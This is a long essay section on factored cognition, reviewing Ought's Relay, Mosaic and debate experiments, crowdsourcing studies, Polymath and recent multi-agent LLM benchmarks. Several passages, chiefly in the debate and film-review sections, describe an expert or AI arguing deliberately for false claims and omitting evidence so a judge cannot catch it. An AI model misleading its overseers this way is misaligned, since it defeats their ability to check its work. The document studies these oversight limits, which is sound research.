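A programmer who has taken an algorithms course could write down the recurrence for 100 in a few minutes, because they have seen almost the same one in the exercise of counting the ways to make change with coins. Engineers who divide a bridge into foundations, towers and deck didn't work out from scratch how those parts interact, and a team that rebuilds an existing program can copy the original's divisions. These people know which parts interact, as the first premise requires, but the third premise doesn't apply to them because somebody else did the learning years ago. Much professional work is like this, and the objection has little force there.

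It has more force on new problems, where there is less earlier work to draw on. Marengo and Dosi point to the history of industries, in which most technologies start out in firms that do nearly everything themselves. Specialist firms split off as the industry grows, and some of them rejoin when it matures. They suggest that the early firms need to control interactions that nobody yet understands, and that the work can spread across firms once a workable design and its standards exist. In that history, the division of labour comes after the main problem has been solved.

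In their model, a borrowed division also has a drawback, because the more finely people divide the work around a settled design, the less likely they are to discover a better one. For example, a city that always has its planners choose the route and its engineers design the vehicle will get competent versions of the tram system it already knows how to build.

### Dividing before understanding

A person who has never seen the recurrence might sort the sums that make 100 by their largest number. If the largest is 60, the other numbers add up to 40 in any way. If the largest is 30, the others add up to 70 and none is bigger than 30. After two or three of these pieces, the person may notice that each is the original question with a smaller total and a limit on the size of the numbers, which is nearly the recurrence. Some pieces contain an enormous number of sums, so this division is a poor way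 to count them, but working on it can teach the person how to make a better one.

If people can revise a division in this way, they don't need all the knowledge before they start. How much they gain depends on the number of rounds. As a toy model, suppose each answer increases a person's understanding by 10%, because people who understand more ask better questions. Their understanding then grows 2.6 times in 10 rounds and about 117 times in 50. The 10% is made up, and real progress comes in jumps. Still, if growth is anything like this, the person dividing the problem has a reason to prefer many short tasks to a few long ones, even though long tasks need fewer interfaces. A month-long project divided into four tasks leaves only three chances to change the plan between tasks.

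The person's own time limits this. They have to take in each answer to ask better questions, and reading a worker's summary teaches less than doing the work. If they study everything the workers did instead, they end up developing the understanding the AI was meant to supply, though probably faster than if they had worked alone.

### Subproblems that leave no trace in the answer

Some subproblems help even though nobody ever combines their results. This happened with logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who worked on it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed the properties such a method should have. He found methods with one of the properties, then several, and finally one with all of them. The finished method has no parts that correspond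 to the separate properties.

This is the clearest case against the first premise. Garrabrant didn't need to know how the properties interacted to work on them one at a time, and a piece of work could be useful without fitting any of the others. A decomposer can write such tasks early, with little understanding, and a task that leads nowhere wastes only some labour. Each property can also be used to check later candidates, because a mathematician can ask for a proof that a candidate has it.

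But the work had no rule for joining the results. Somebody had to learn from all the partial methods and then invent a new one, and that step was neither short nor easy to delegate. Subproblems of this kind therefore make claim 2 easier to satisfy, but the difficulty remains in claim 5, that someone can join the results into a whole.

### Whether understanding is itself built by division

In ordinary thinking, people divide a problem while they are still coming to understand it, whereas the second premise assumes they understand it first. Someone who can't multiply 23 by 14 at a glance works out 23 × 10 and 23 × 4, then adds 230 and 92. Someone choosing a present asks what the friend likes, then what the friend would never buy for themselves. People find these smaller questions one at a time, each depending on the answers so far, without planning the whole division in advance. If thinking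 works this way, then learning which parts of a problem interact also consists of small questions, and a person could hand some of them to an AI.

The weak point is choosing the next question. Someone working alone for a year can switch between asking and answering thousands of times while remembering what they learn. If they use short-lived workers instead, they switch far less often and receive each answer as text, which leaves out anything the worker noticed but thought irrelevant. They can ask a worker what to look into next, but a useful reply depends on everything they have learned so far, and writing that down may take longer than thinking of the question themselves.

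How much this matters varies greatly between problems that look alike. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is also about sums. It holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians worked on it well into this century and answered many smaller questions about primes, but they didn't find a set of smaller questions whose answers would settle it. Extra workers to answer questions would have been of limited use to them, because they lacked the right questions.

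## Experiments with people who each saw only part of a problem

The puzzle about writing 100 as a sum comes from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve with short programs. In autumn 2018, Ought used 40 of the site's problems to test whether people can solve a hard problem when each of them works on it only briefly. In its game, Relay, the first player had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code in a shared editor. A new player who had seen none of this then took over for ten minutes, followed by another, until someone's program produced the right answer, which the website confirmed automatically.

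Nobody divided the problems beforehand, so each player had to choose the next small piece of work minutes after first seeing the problem. Nobody had the whole problem in mind.

In all, 103 programmers volunteered and put in 48 hours. They solved four of the 40 problems.

Most problems got very little time, so this result is not a clear failure. In a slightly earlier count published by Ought, players had taken 281 turns on 40 problems, 41 of them on a single problem. The other 39 problems averaged about six turns each, or an hour. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem of this kind, and the researchers had expected the relay to be much slower than that. Many of the chains therefore stopped before they could reasonably have succeeded.

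The chain of 41 players had enough time but still failed. The players had to count the numbers of up to 40 digits that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits differ by exactly one. A program can do this by building the numbers digit by digit and recording which digits it has used. One wrong line in the players' program left the first digit unrecorded, so the program would leave out 9876543210, where 9 appears only as the first digit. The mistake was still there when the last player finished, because the code had grown too big for anyone to search in ten minutes.

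A small test would have exposed the mistake. Only one ten-digit number qualifies, 9876543210, and the faulty program finds none. Running the program for ten digits and checking that the answer is 1 is a very good short, checkable task, but only someone who suspects the code and knows the problem well enough to work out the small case by hand would think of it. Ought thought three habits had helped: writing tests for parts of a problem, keeping a list of next steps, and using part of each turn to tidy up for the next player.

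One player later recalled making the most progress when the notes ended in a clear next step. On a problem about primes, someone had noted that the group needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and the player could write the test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. On other problems, the player opened a ten-page document and spent the whole turn reading it.

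### What the relay can support

The researchers claimed only that inexperienced Relay players are probably slower than one person working alone. They didn't conclude that Relay is much less efficient, because they hadn't run a rigorous comparison and players might have improved with practice. Ought also noted that some volunteers couldn't have solved these problems however the work was organized.

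Critics of factored cognition have passed on a participant's harsher account. In that account, turns lasted about five minutes, players kept repeating each other's work, and the notes were mostly useless. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

The turns in fact lasted ten minutes, and the researchers published examples of players building on each other's work. On one problem, players improved on what they inherited and had the right answer after three turns. On another, 13 turns brought the answer to within a hundred-millionth of the correct value. The researchers don't mention anyone solving a problem alone, but nothing in their account rules it out. If the participant's story is true, some of the four successes shouldn't count as successes of division, since a person who solves a problem alone hasn't divided it.

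At least one AI safety researcher had predicted this before anyone played. For problems that take one person about 45 minutes, the researcher thought the fifth player might well read the question, ignore the first four players' work and see the answer. For a harder problem, the researcher predicted that the relay would need more than 50 times as long as one person, and would probably never finish unless an expert happened to take part.

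### Splitting a question into a tree

Relay let players organise the work however they liked, but Ought's other program, Mosaic, imposed a structure. Each participant saw one question and could either answer it or write subquestions for others, who saw only the subquestion they were given. The answers went back to the person who had asked. Each participant therefore decided only a small part of how the problem was divided.

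Late in 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions in Mosaic with seven to ten people each. Nearly all the sessions used reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and participants usually had 90 seconds per question or subquestion. The participants came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar places. Stuhlmüller confirmed that Ought's early participants already knew the research and its purpose, so they were probably better prepared than strangers.

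Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, or 6 to 24 times as long. Because sessions lasted an hour, the groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that with more practice and time the participants could have learned to solve these questions reliably.

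Much of the slowdown comes from how quickly the trees grow. If every question splits into three and the splitting goes five levels deep, the tree holds 364 questions. At 90 seconds each, they take about nine hours, not counting the time to go back and combine the answers. To save time, the researchers used "oracles", people who knew the full background and directly answered subquestions that could clearly be divided, so that everyone else could work on the doubtful ones. They had also planned to have a person decide who should work on which question next, but this was harder than they expected, and they wrote software to do it.

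In March 2019, Ought stopped having people solve problems this way because any task of interesting complexity needed an extremely large tree of subproblems. The researchers also saw little point in building an answer from many tiny steps when an expert could simply give it. They still needed a way for someone who knows less than the expert to tell whether the answer is good, so they began dividing up the checking instead.

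This changed what the experiments could show, because checking an answer by division leaves much less to discover than solving a problem by division. The checker starts with a finished answer, or two rival ones, and doesn't have to find the parts of an unsolved problem. People who hand an AI a 16-hour task must be able to check each result, but they still need to find the parts of an unsolved problem to decide what the task should be.

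### Judging experts without reading what they read

In the new experiments, a judge had to say what a critic thought of an album. The critic's review, from the music site Pitchfork, was far longer than the 650 characters the judge could read. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to convince the judge of a plausible wrong one. The judge could ask them up to six questions before choosing. Each question also received two rival answers, and a new judge with the same reading limit chose between them. The experts could not lie about a quotation or where it appeared in the text, so each line of questioning could end with reliable evidence.

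One of these trees ran for over two months. Participants asked 42 subquestions, and 22 people completed 195 assignments, but no one reached a decision on the original question. The rules allowed much bigger trees, since three levels with six questions per judge can hold 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 subquestions.

Ought responded by having the two experts agree on a single path through the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. A three-level tree then needs at most three questions. But the saving comes from letting the experts, who have read the whole review, choose the path. The honest expert has to recognise which branch will expose the lie.

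The judges wrote the questions, and the researchers had hoped that people competing to win would develop good ways of questioning. Instead, players found tactics that suited this game and this kind of text, but few that would help with anything else. Ought concluded that a few people would need to work on strategies in long stretches, and that some background in probability and logic helped. This is some of the most direct evidence about claim 2, because willing participants with quick feedback didn't learn to divide even a reading exercise well just by doing it many times.

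In one strategy, the judge avoided the difficulty by asking both experts how to tell which answer was better, then working through the procedure they gave. The experts, who know the text, then divide the problem, though one of them is trying to cheat. The researchers thought none of the strategies they had collected was sufficient on its own, and they hadn't yet shown that the method reliably picked out the honest expert.

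### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought then made the task smaller and stopped asking the judges to divide it themselves. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) reports the results for arguments about 51 film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert, who was an Ought employee, read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, then wrote the best short argument for the claim, even if it was false. A typical argument had about three subclaims, each with quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, picked quotations to undermine the argument.

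Each judge saw only one step of an argument and hadn't read the review. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and were told to assume the subclaims were true. Each judge gave a probability that the claim they were judging was true, and at least four people judged every step. An argument passed only if all its steps passed.

For comparison, other judges saw only the claim (depth 0) or the claim with quotations but no subclaims (depth 1). The full arguments had depth 2. The analysis used 2,722 judgments, and 49 of the arguments had enough judgments at every step.

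| | Claim alone (depth 0) | Claim and quotations (depth 1) | Claim, subclaims and quotations (depth 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

A judge who rejected every claim without reading it would score 0.51. Judges who saw an argument scored higher, and they rarely accepted a false claim, which was the error the researchers most wanted to avoid.

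These figures are best cases, though, because the researchers chose how sceptical a judge to listen to and how high a probability to demand after seeing the results, separately for each depth. At depth 2, the best setting in effect let each step's most doubtful judge veto it by giving it a probability below 23%. Two other settings they tried gave accuracies of 0.59 and 0.55. Choosing settings this way produced an accuracy of 0.55 even at depth 0, where judges had nothing to base a judgement on. When the researchers simply asked people to guess whether a bare claim was true, 20 of 51 guesses were right.

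The comparison between depths 1 and 2 matters most for the proposal, because only depth 2 splits an argument among several people. Judges got 33 of 51 right at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2, which the researchers acknowledged doesn't show a real difference. The quotations clearly helped, but it is unclear whether dividing the argument did, especially as some depth-2 judges had slightly more text to read.

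Longer arguments would also make true claims less likely to be accepted, because every step has to pass. The depth-2 arguments averaged 4.2 steps, and judges accepted 42% of true claims. If steps pass or fail independently, each step of a sound argument passed about 81% of the time. Ought hoped eventually to use depth-5 arguments, which have 121 steps if every claim has three subclaims. At 81% per step, a sound argument of that length would have almost no chance of passing. For even half of them to pass, judges would have to accept sound steps 99.4% of the time. A more forgiving rule would accept more true claims, but also more false ones.

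### Quotations without their setting

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The argument for it quoted Ebert's review, which described activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as being about "slumming brats". Those words alone make the claim seem likely. Ebert meant immature people in their twenties, as various remarks in the review show (one of the characters has a college degree). But no single quotation of the permitted length was enough to correct the impression left by "kids" and "brats", so the second expert knew the claim was false but couldn't demonstrate it within the rules.

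Another false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the politics, that the film's reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread despite the ban. Judges accepted the argument, but the reviewer was actually pleased that the film's artistic treatment of history was spreading. No subclaim connected the reviewer's pleasure to the politics, and the judges didn't notice that this link was missing. The second expert couldn't point it out because experts could rebut only with quotations, and there is no passage to quote for a missing link.

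At an intermediate setting, judges accepted nine false claims. In eight cases, they had not noticed that key evidence was missing. Judges also rejected true claims when a few short quotations couldn't convey the evidence, such as when a review shows that a film is daring by spending two paragraphs on its scenes.

In this experiment, the people who wrote the division had read the review, knew whether the claim was true, and had been told to pick claims that a depth-2 argument would support well. Ought listed these among its own methodological flaws, since results for claims chosen this way are little guide to claims in general. The experiment therefore tests whether judgments from people with partial views add up to a sound one when someone with the full view has done the dividing, and under those conditions the answer was "somewhat". It hardly tests whether people can find a good division.

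### Paying crowds for small pieces

Long before Ought, businesses were paying people online a few cents at a time to label photographs or transcribe recordings. In 2011, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a system called CrowdForge to test whether such workers could do more complex jobs. It ran on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

For an article about New York City, one worker wrote an outline with headings such as history, getting there and attractions. Other workers each contributed a single fact for one heading. A third group turned the facts under each heading into a paragraph, and the software put the paragraphs one after another. An article took about 36 small tasks and cost $3.26. The researchers also paid eight people about $3 each to write a whole article alone.

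Fifteen other workers rated each article out of five. The group's articles averaged 4.01, the individuals' 3.75, and an entry from the Simple English Wikipedia 3.95. The group's articles were also longer and more consistent. This is a better result for dividing work than any Ought got, but there were only five group articles, and the raters came from the same marketplace as the writers.

It also helps that an encyclopaedia article is easier to divide than most writing. A paragraph on attractions needs almost nothing from the paragraph on history, so the software could join them without anyone reading the whole. Nobody with special knowledge wrote the outline, but most adults know roughly what belongs in an article about a city. In one case a worker wrote a bad outline, which harmed everything produced after it. When the researchers later had workers merge three outlines into one, other workers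 preferred the merged versions 61% of the time.

A harder test was to turn a scientific paper into a newspaper story. The researchers needed help dividing this task, so they worked with two professional journalists who knew what such a story contains. They first gave workers the paper and asked for the single most important thing a general reader should know, but that was too much for one small task. They had to try several versions. The one that worked gave workers the paper's abstract instead of the full text, along with a worked example from another paper. The final process had 31 kinds of subtask and used 262 contributions, at a cost of about $100.

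The results impressed one of the journalists, and four raters gave the best opening paragraph 6.25 out of 7 and the worst 1.25. None of the openings or descriptions mentioned that song popularity was highly unpredictable. The paper's author considered this finding important, and remarked that many real reporters had missed it too. But most of the understanding came from the people who designed the subtasks, before the crowd began.

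### Doing without anyone who sees the whole

*The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016), also from Carnegie Mellon, notes that projects of this sort usually depend on a few people who keep track of the whole. The researchers tested whether small contributions could produce a coherent overview without such people. According to Carnegie Mellon University (2016), the system answered 11 questions, such as how to unclog a bathroom drain, and raters preferred its answers to the top Google results, except when those results were travel sites.

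No worker oversaw the others, but the researchers had designed how the work was divided, according to Neuroscience News' *Crowd Augmented Cognition*. The researchers needed to understand the kind of task, but they didn't need to know anything about drains. The same steps of collecting what many websites advise, sorting it into topics and writing up each topic also work for many other questions. Where a hard problem contains a lot of work like this, a person can write good subtasks without solving anything first.

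Product design and software engineering were harder to divide. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues hired experts instead of casual workers and linked their tasks in a sequence, with software to manage the handovers. Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on the system, later explained in the slides for a talk that such teams could revise an interface but not design a product, and could build a quick prototype but not engineer the software (Bernstein, 2017). The group had failed to find a process with enough structure for a computer to manage that didn't also constrain the workers.

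Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, followed 22 workers in six teams that were building web applications to a fixed plan. Having a fixed plan helped the workers coordinate, but it often kept them from changing the plan when their work showed it was wrong. The researchers argue that every sufficiently complex goal requires such changes, and that a better plan wouldn't remove the need for them.

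That is strong evidence against writing all the subtasks at the start, and weaker evidence against short tasks themselves. Bernstein and his colleagues later built online organisations that could rearrange themselves during a project, and used them for product design, software and games. In the AI proposal, too, a person can change the plan after each result. But in the teams, the workers noticed that the plan had to change while they were doing the job, whereas a person who reads only finished outputs would have to notice this without doing the work.

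### Mathematicians who could read everything

In 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers started the first Polymath project by posting an unsolved problem on his blog and inviting others to help solve it in the comments. As in Relay, many people each added a little, but anyone could read the entire discussion, stay as long as they liked and come back the next day. Gowers and the other regular contributors were also experts who could keep much of the problem in mind. Polymath therefore shows what many contributors can do together, but it provides very little evidence about what they can do when each sees only part of the problem.

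A later Polymath project did divide cleanly. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are no more than 70 million apart. His argument used an estimate of how evenly the primes are spread to find a number k such that any suitable pattern of k numbers, slid along the number line, contains at least two primes infinitely often. The width of the narrowest such pattern then limits the gap. To lower this limit, some contributors improved the estimate, others got a smaller k out of it, and others searched for narrower patterns. Each group needed only one or two figures from the group before it.

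The project lowered the limit from 70 million to 4,680. James Maynard, working separately, then found a better way to obtain k and reached 600, and the project used his idea to reach 246.

The organisers, who included Terence Tao, took the division from Zhang's proof, so it depended on one person having already solved the main problem. It worked very well for the steady improvements between that proof and the biggest later change, which came from someone who rethought one of the steps instead of improving it.

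### Comparing divisions of the same problem

A group may fail in one of these experiments because the problem is indivisible or because people divided it badly. To tell which, a researcher has to give out the same problem several times, divided differently each time. Zoe Szajnfarber and her co-authors did this with a robotics problem in a series of NASA contests.

Contests suit this purpose because the organisers must publish each piece before anyone enters, so the solvers don't choose how to divide the problem. If solvers do well under one division and badly under another, the problem was divisible and the second division cut it in the wrong places. If they do badly under every division, the problem may still be divisible, because the set may not include a better division. The simulations by Marengo and colleagues had the same limit. A contest also shows which division is best only after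 people have done the work several times, which would be too expensive for a large project.

### From human workers to AI workers

Relay was slow mostly because people read slowly and each player started from nothing. Someone with ten minutes can spend all ten reading the notes, whereas an AI model reads ten pages in seconds. An AI task can also be far longer than a Relay turn. METR puts Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at 16 hours of human work, which would fill 96 Relay turns. Players took several turns to learn to leave their work in order for the next person, but developers can train that habit into a model once and every copy will have it. The failure of a human relay in 2018 is therefore weak evidence that a relay of AI models would fail now.

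Advocates of factored cognition also never expected a few dozen people to solve the hardest problems. They counted on enormous trees of subtasks, which would be practical only once AI did the work, and some thought the method could succeed even if no experiment with people ever showed it. That's a fair reading of the theory, but it means small experiments with people can neither confirm nor refute it, so its support has to come from tests with AI.

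Some crowd work methods also apply to AI. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) draws on 107 papers to show how these methods can help people who link up calls to language models. One such method is redundancy, in which several workers do the same step. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time. Human judges often err for different reasons, and the film-review judges disagreed widely. Five copies of one AI model share the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If they always did, their majority would be right only 70% of the time, the same as a single copy. Combining judges may therefore work less well with AI than it did in Ought's experiments.

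The results about people's own part in the work apply most directly to the proposal, because it replaces the workers with AI but leaves people to divide the problem and judge the results. Ought's participants had trouble inventing good questions, and its judges accepted arguments with a crucial piece missing. Better workers won't remove these difficulties, because neither came from the workers being slow or unskilled. They may make matters worse, since an AI trying to get a weak result accepted can leave out the evidence against it, and a person who sees only one step can't notice the omission. Ought proposed letting the second expert write in plain words what an argument lacked, instead of only quoting from the review, but it hadn't yet tried this when it published the film-review results.

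## What is lost between the person who divides the work and the worker

The film-review judges who accepted false claims saw one step of an argument and couldn't tell what that step left out. A worker with a short task is in a similar position. Claim 3 is that the task can include what its worker needs to know, and this claim can fail in three ways.

Suppose a planner asks a worker to find what five tram lines cost to build. After twenty years of reading budgets, the planner may sense when a published cost is suspiciously low but be unable to explain why. The planner may also know that one line reused an old railway bed, but not mention it because it seems irrelevant to looking up a number. The worker may notice that three of the cities paid for moving water pipes out of a separate budget, but send back only the five figures and page numbers the planner requested. All five figures are correct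 and pass the check, but the comparison that uses them is wrong.

### Sticky information

In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, defined the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra cost of getting it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Stickiness therefore depends partly on the receiver. A mathematician may be able to use a program for drawing fractals at once, while an artist would have to learn the mathematics first.

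Some information is sticky because the person who has it can't state it. Swimmers stay afloat partly by never fully emptying their lungs, and most probably don't know they do this. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom von Hippel quotes, thought such skills could be passed on only by example, from master to apprentice. A worker who stops after one task doesn't get that kind of training.

The economist David Teece measured the cost of passing on know-how in 26 international projects where one firm taught another a technology and both cooperated fully. Not counting machines and blueprints, this averaged 19% of project costs and ranged from 2% to 59%. If the cost of instructing workers varies as much, explanation will be a small expense in some divided projects and the largest in others.

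Other information would take only a sentence to state, but nobody knows to pick it out from the many other facts they could write down. A scientist who had thought about copying another laboratory's gravitational wave detector said the copy might fail because, for example, the original's technician always laid an issue of *Physical Review* on the freshly glued parts as a weight, and nobody thought to mention it.

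Von Hippel and a colleague, Marcie Tyre, saw the same thing in 27 breakdowns of machines that assemble circuit boards. The engineers' laboratory was two to three hours by car from the factory, and they switched between the two about twice per breakdown, in some cases seven times. Each fact was easy enough to send, but the engineers could find out which ones they needed only by working on the fault in the factory. Sending everything beforehand would have meant describing the whole factory.

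Von Hippel argued that going back and forth like this is worthwhile when the results being exchanged are easier to transfer than the knowledge behind them. An artist can order a green of an exact hue without explaining the painting, and the paint maker can deliver it without explaining the chemistry. A Danish bakery developed a frozen cake for a British chain. The cake was meant for a kind of social gathering that Danes don't hold. The bakery sent five versions in three months, and the chain's test kitchen baked, tasted and commented on them, so the bakers didn't have to understand the gathering.

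This is a useful test of an interface. The number of trains in the transit comparison passes it. A report that "this line of research looks dead" fails, because whoever plans the next experiment needs the reasons, and explaining those may be as hard as explaining everything the last worker did.

### The time a worker spends reading

Even when somebody has written everything down, each new worker has to read it. Suppose a job needs W minutes of actual work, and each worker has T minutes and spends the first r reading. Each worker then has T − r minutes left for the work, so the job takes W/(T − r) workers.

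An hour's work split into ten-minute turns takes ten workers if each spends four minutes of the turn reading. If each spends eight minutes reading, it takes 30, so doubling the reading triples the labour. If reading takes all ten minutes, the job never finishes. The player in Ought's relay who spent a whole turn on a ten-page document had reached that limit.

Notes also tend to grow. Suppose each turn lasts 10 minutes, and reading takes four minutes on the first turn and half a minute longer on each later one. The thirteenth worker then spends the whole turn reading, and the job stops for good with 39 of its 60 minutes of work done. With 12-minute turns, eleven workers finish it. A small difference in turn length can therefore determine whether a relay succeeds or fails, which is one reason to be careful with Ought's results.

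AI workers are far from this limit, because they read quickly and can take on much longer tasks. A planner can also give them every document and message from the project without sorting them first, which passes on many facts that nobody had recognised as important.

But r counts only the time spent reading what somebody wrote down. The planner's sense of when a budget looks suspicious isn't in any document, and neither is the last worker's reason for dropping an approach, unless that worker recorded it. The next worker can rediscover this knowledge, which takes time just as reading does, or guess, which takes almost no time but can cause an error that shows up later in the result.

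### Workers who live for one day

In iterated amplification, the AI imitates people who work for a day at most, because developers couldn't collect enough examples from people who each worked for a month. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put an extreme case of this to Christiano. He imagined copies of a single agent that each run for one day. The agent is clever, starts out knowing arithmetic, and can get as far as algebra by evening. He asked how any number of these copies, working one after another, could invent Hessian-free optimization.

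Hessian-free optimization trains neural networks using the curvature of the network's error (how the slope changes as the weights change), without writing out the full table of curvatures, called the Hessian. For a network with a million weights, this table has a trillion entries. Yudkowsky chose the method because it has no everyday analogy. Acceleration gives people some idea of a second derivative, but he knew of no analogy that would let someone without calculus design anything with this method. Even if one existed, he thought someone without calculus would be very unlikely to come up with that analogy. In terms of the reading model, algebra already takes the whole day, so for calculus r is larger than T and more workers don't help.

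Yudkowsky could see no way for the agents to succeed except by carrying out the steps of some intelligent program that none of them understood. Their good intentions would then give no protection, because an agent can apply its values only to things it understands. Agents who don't know what Hessian-free optimization is can't tell whether the group is using it for good or harm.

Christiano replied that the obvious way to convince him was to run the experiment, though not with this example, which was far beyond the AI of the time. He thought amplification could do things that looked harder to him, but wasn't sure what Yudkowsky would count as harder. He agreed that the method can't do better than a person who thinks for as long as they like. He also expected people with only a short time each to eventually converge on good enough answers.

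On safety, Christiano argued that systems go wrong because of particular optimisation pressures, so he wanted to build weak agents without such pressures and combine them without adding any. He denied that this relied on good parts making a good whole. He granted that well-meaning agents can together carry out a harmful optimisation, and that his method fails if they do. He said the remaining dispute was about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and hoped to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results. Ought's relay, later that year, was roughly such a test, but it was too small to settle the question.

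The puzzle about sums that make 100 partly supports both sides. People who can only add could fill in its table, so a group can reach results that no worker understands. But somebody had to invent the recurrence, and Yudkowsky is asking about that kind of step.

Yudkowsky's example no longer applies as he put it, because today's AI models already know calculus when they start a task. But a similar problem remains with ideas that come up during a project. If one worker finds a new way of looking at the problem, the next worker and the person in charge both have to learn it from the notes. People have years to learn rather than a day, but if the workers produce new ideas faster than the person in charge can learn them, that person ends up like Yudkowsky's agents, approving steps of something they don't understand.

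### One agent against several

Researchers have since measured what AI agents lose when they share a task. Kim and colleagues found that teams gained most on financial analysis and lost most on planning. They attribute the loss to teams having to compress into messages what a single agent keeps in one full record of everything it has read and done. Their tests, on models from 2025 or earlier, also covered kinds of work with results between these two. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's score.

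| Task | Single agent's score | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| Everyday office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

On a sixth kind of task, command-line work, agents that worked separately gained 1.7% and a team with a coordinator lost 19.2%. Across all six, the average change was −0.3%. Teams tended to help where a single agent scored below about 45%, but they helped a lot only where the work could be split into parts done in parallel. In finance, one agent could read regulatory news while others studied company filings and the effect on operations. In the planning game, a single agent made a stone wall in three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting.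 A team assigned the recipe lookup and the inventory check to separate agents, though the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues set equal computing budgets, which put teams at a disadvantage because every message between agents left less of the budget for reasoning. But a person using the proposal could pay for more AI work.

One of their results also suggests that dividing work does not always lose information. They counted how often agents failed to use something established earlier in the task. The rate was 16% to 25% for single agents, about the same for teams whose members never communicated, and 8.3% for teams with a coordinator. The coordinator read and combined everyone's results, which evidently recovered more information than the messages had lost.

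Some of what teams gain may come from specialised instructions, which don't require a team. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of written skills can come close to a team's performance while using much less text. This stops working when the library grows too large, especially if it contains easily confused skills.

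### How the teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 records of AI teams working in seven software frameworks. They read 150 of the records closely and defined 14 kinds of failure, which fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Agents sometimes withheld information that another agent needed or ignored what another had told them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) links the three groups to the instructions each agent receives, the handovers between agents and the criteria for a finished job, which are close to the subjects of claims 3 and 4.

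In an early version of the work, the researchers tried clearer roles and better coordination, but *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that these measures weren't enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that better models won't remove all the failures either, because a badly organised group fails even when its members are capable. They studied models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so this is a forecast about later ones. Their catalogue of failures also can't show how many came from dividing the work, since some of those listed, such as memory lapses and needless repetition, can happen to an agent working alone.

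Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, made that comparison directly. They wrote 652 programming tasks, each with two new features to add to existing software. Two agents each wrote one feature in a separate copy of the code. Neither saw the other's instructions, but they could message each other at any time. A program then merged their work and ran the tests for both features. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half as often as one agent that wrote both features. On a set of 46 tasks, which must have been easier than most, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

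Letting the agents talk made no significant difference to success, but it did make their edits collide less often, especially when they exchanged plans at the start. In one case, two agents agreed exactly who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use, and the merged program failed.

The researchers also examined 50 failures to find their causes. In 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a question unanswered. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. In the other 42%, an agent clearly described what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if it hadn't. For claim 3 to hold, therefore, the task must contain the right information and the worker must also use it.

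These figures describe a worst case for dividing work. The researchers chose features that touch the same code, and in 77% of the tasks even their own model solutions for the two features conflicted. Nobody planned the split or wrote down an interface. Someone dividing the work sensibly would have given both features to one worker, or settled the shared values first. When the agents succeeded, they had often done something like this themselves, such as naming exact line ranges or offering two fully specified plans to choose from.

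### A company that argued against teams

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reached a similar view from experience. Walden Yan's *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent that splits up the task of copying the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies between green pipes. One helper builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that moves wrongly. Giving both helpers the original request fixes the misunderstanding, but the bird and the background may still come out in different styles. Every action involves small unwritten decisions, and helpers who can't see each other's work make them differently.

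Yan advised giving each agent the full record of earlier work, not just a message about it, and by default letting one agent do the whole job in sequence. For very long jobs, he suggested using another model to condense the record, which he admitted was hard to get right. He thought helpers that only answer questions were safer, and noted that Anthropic's Claude Code mostly used its helpers this way at the time.

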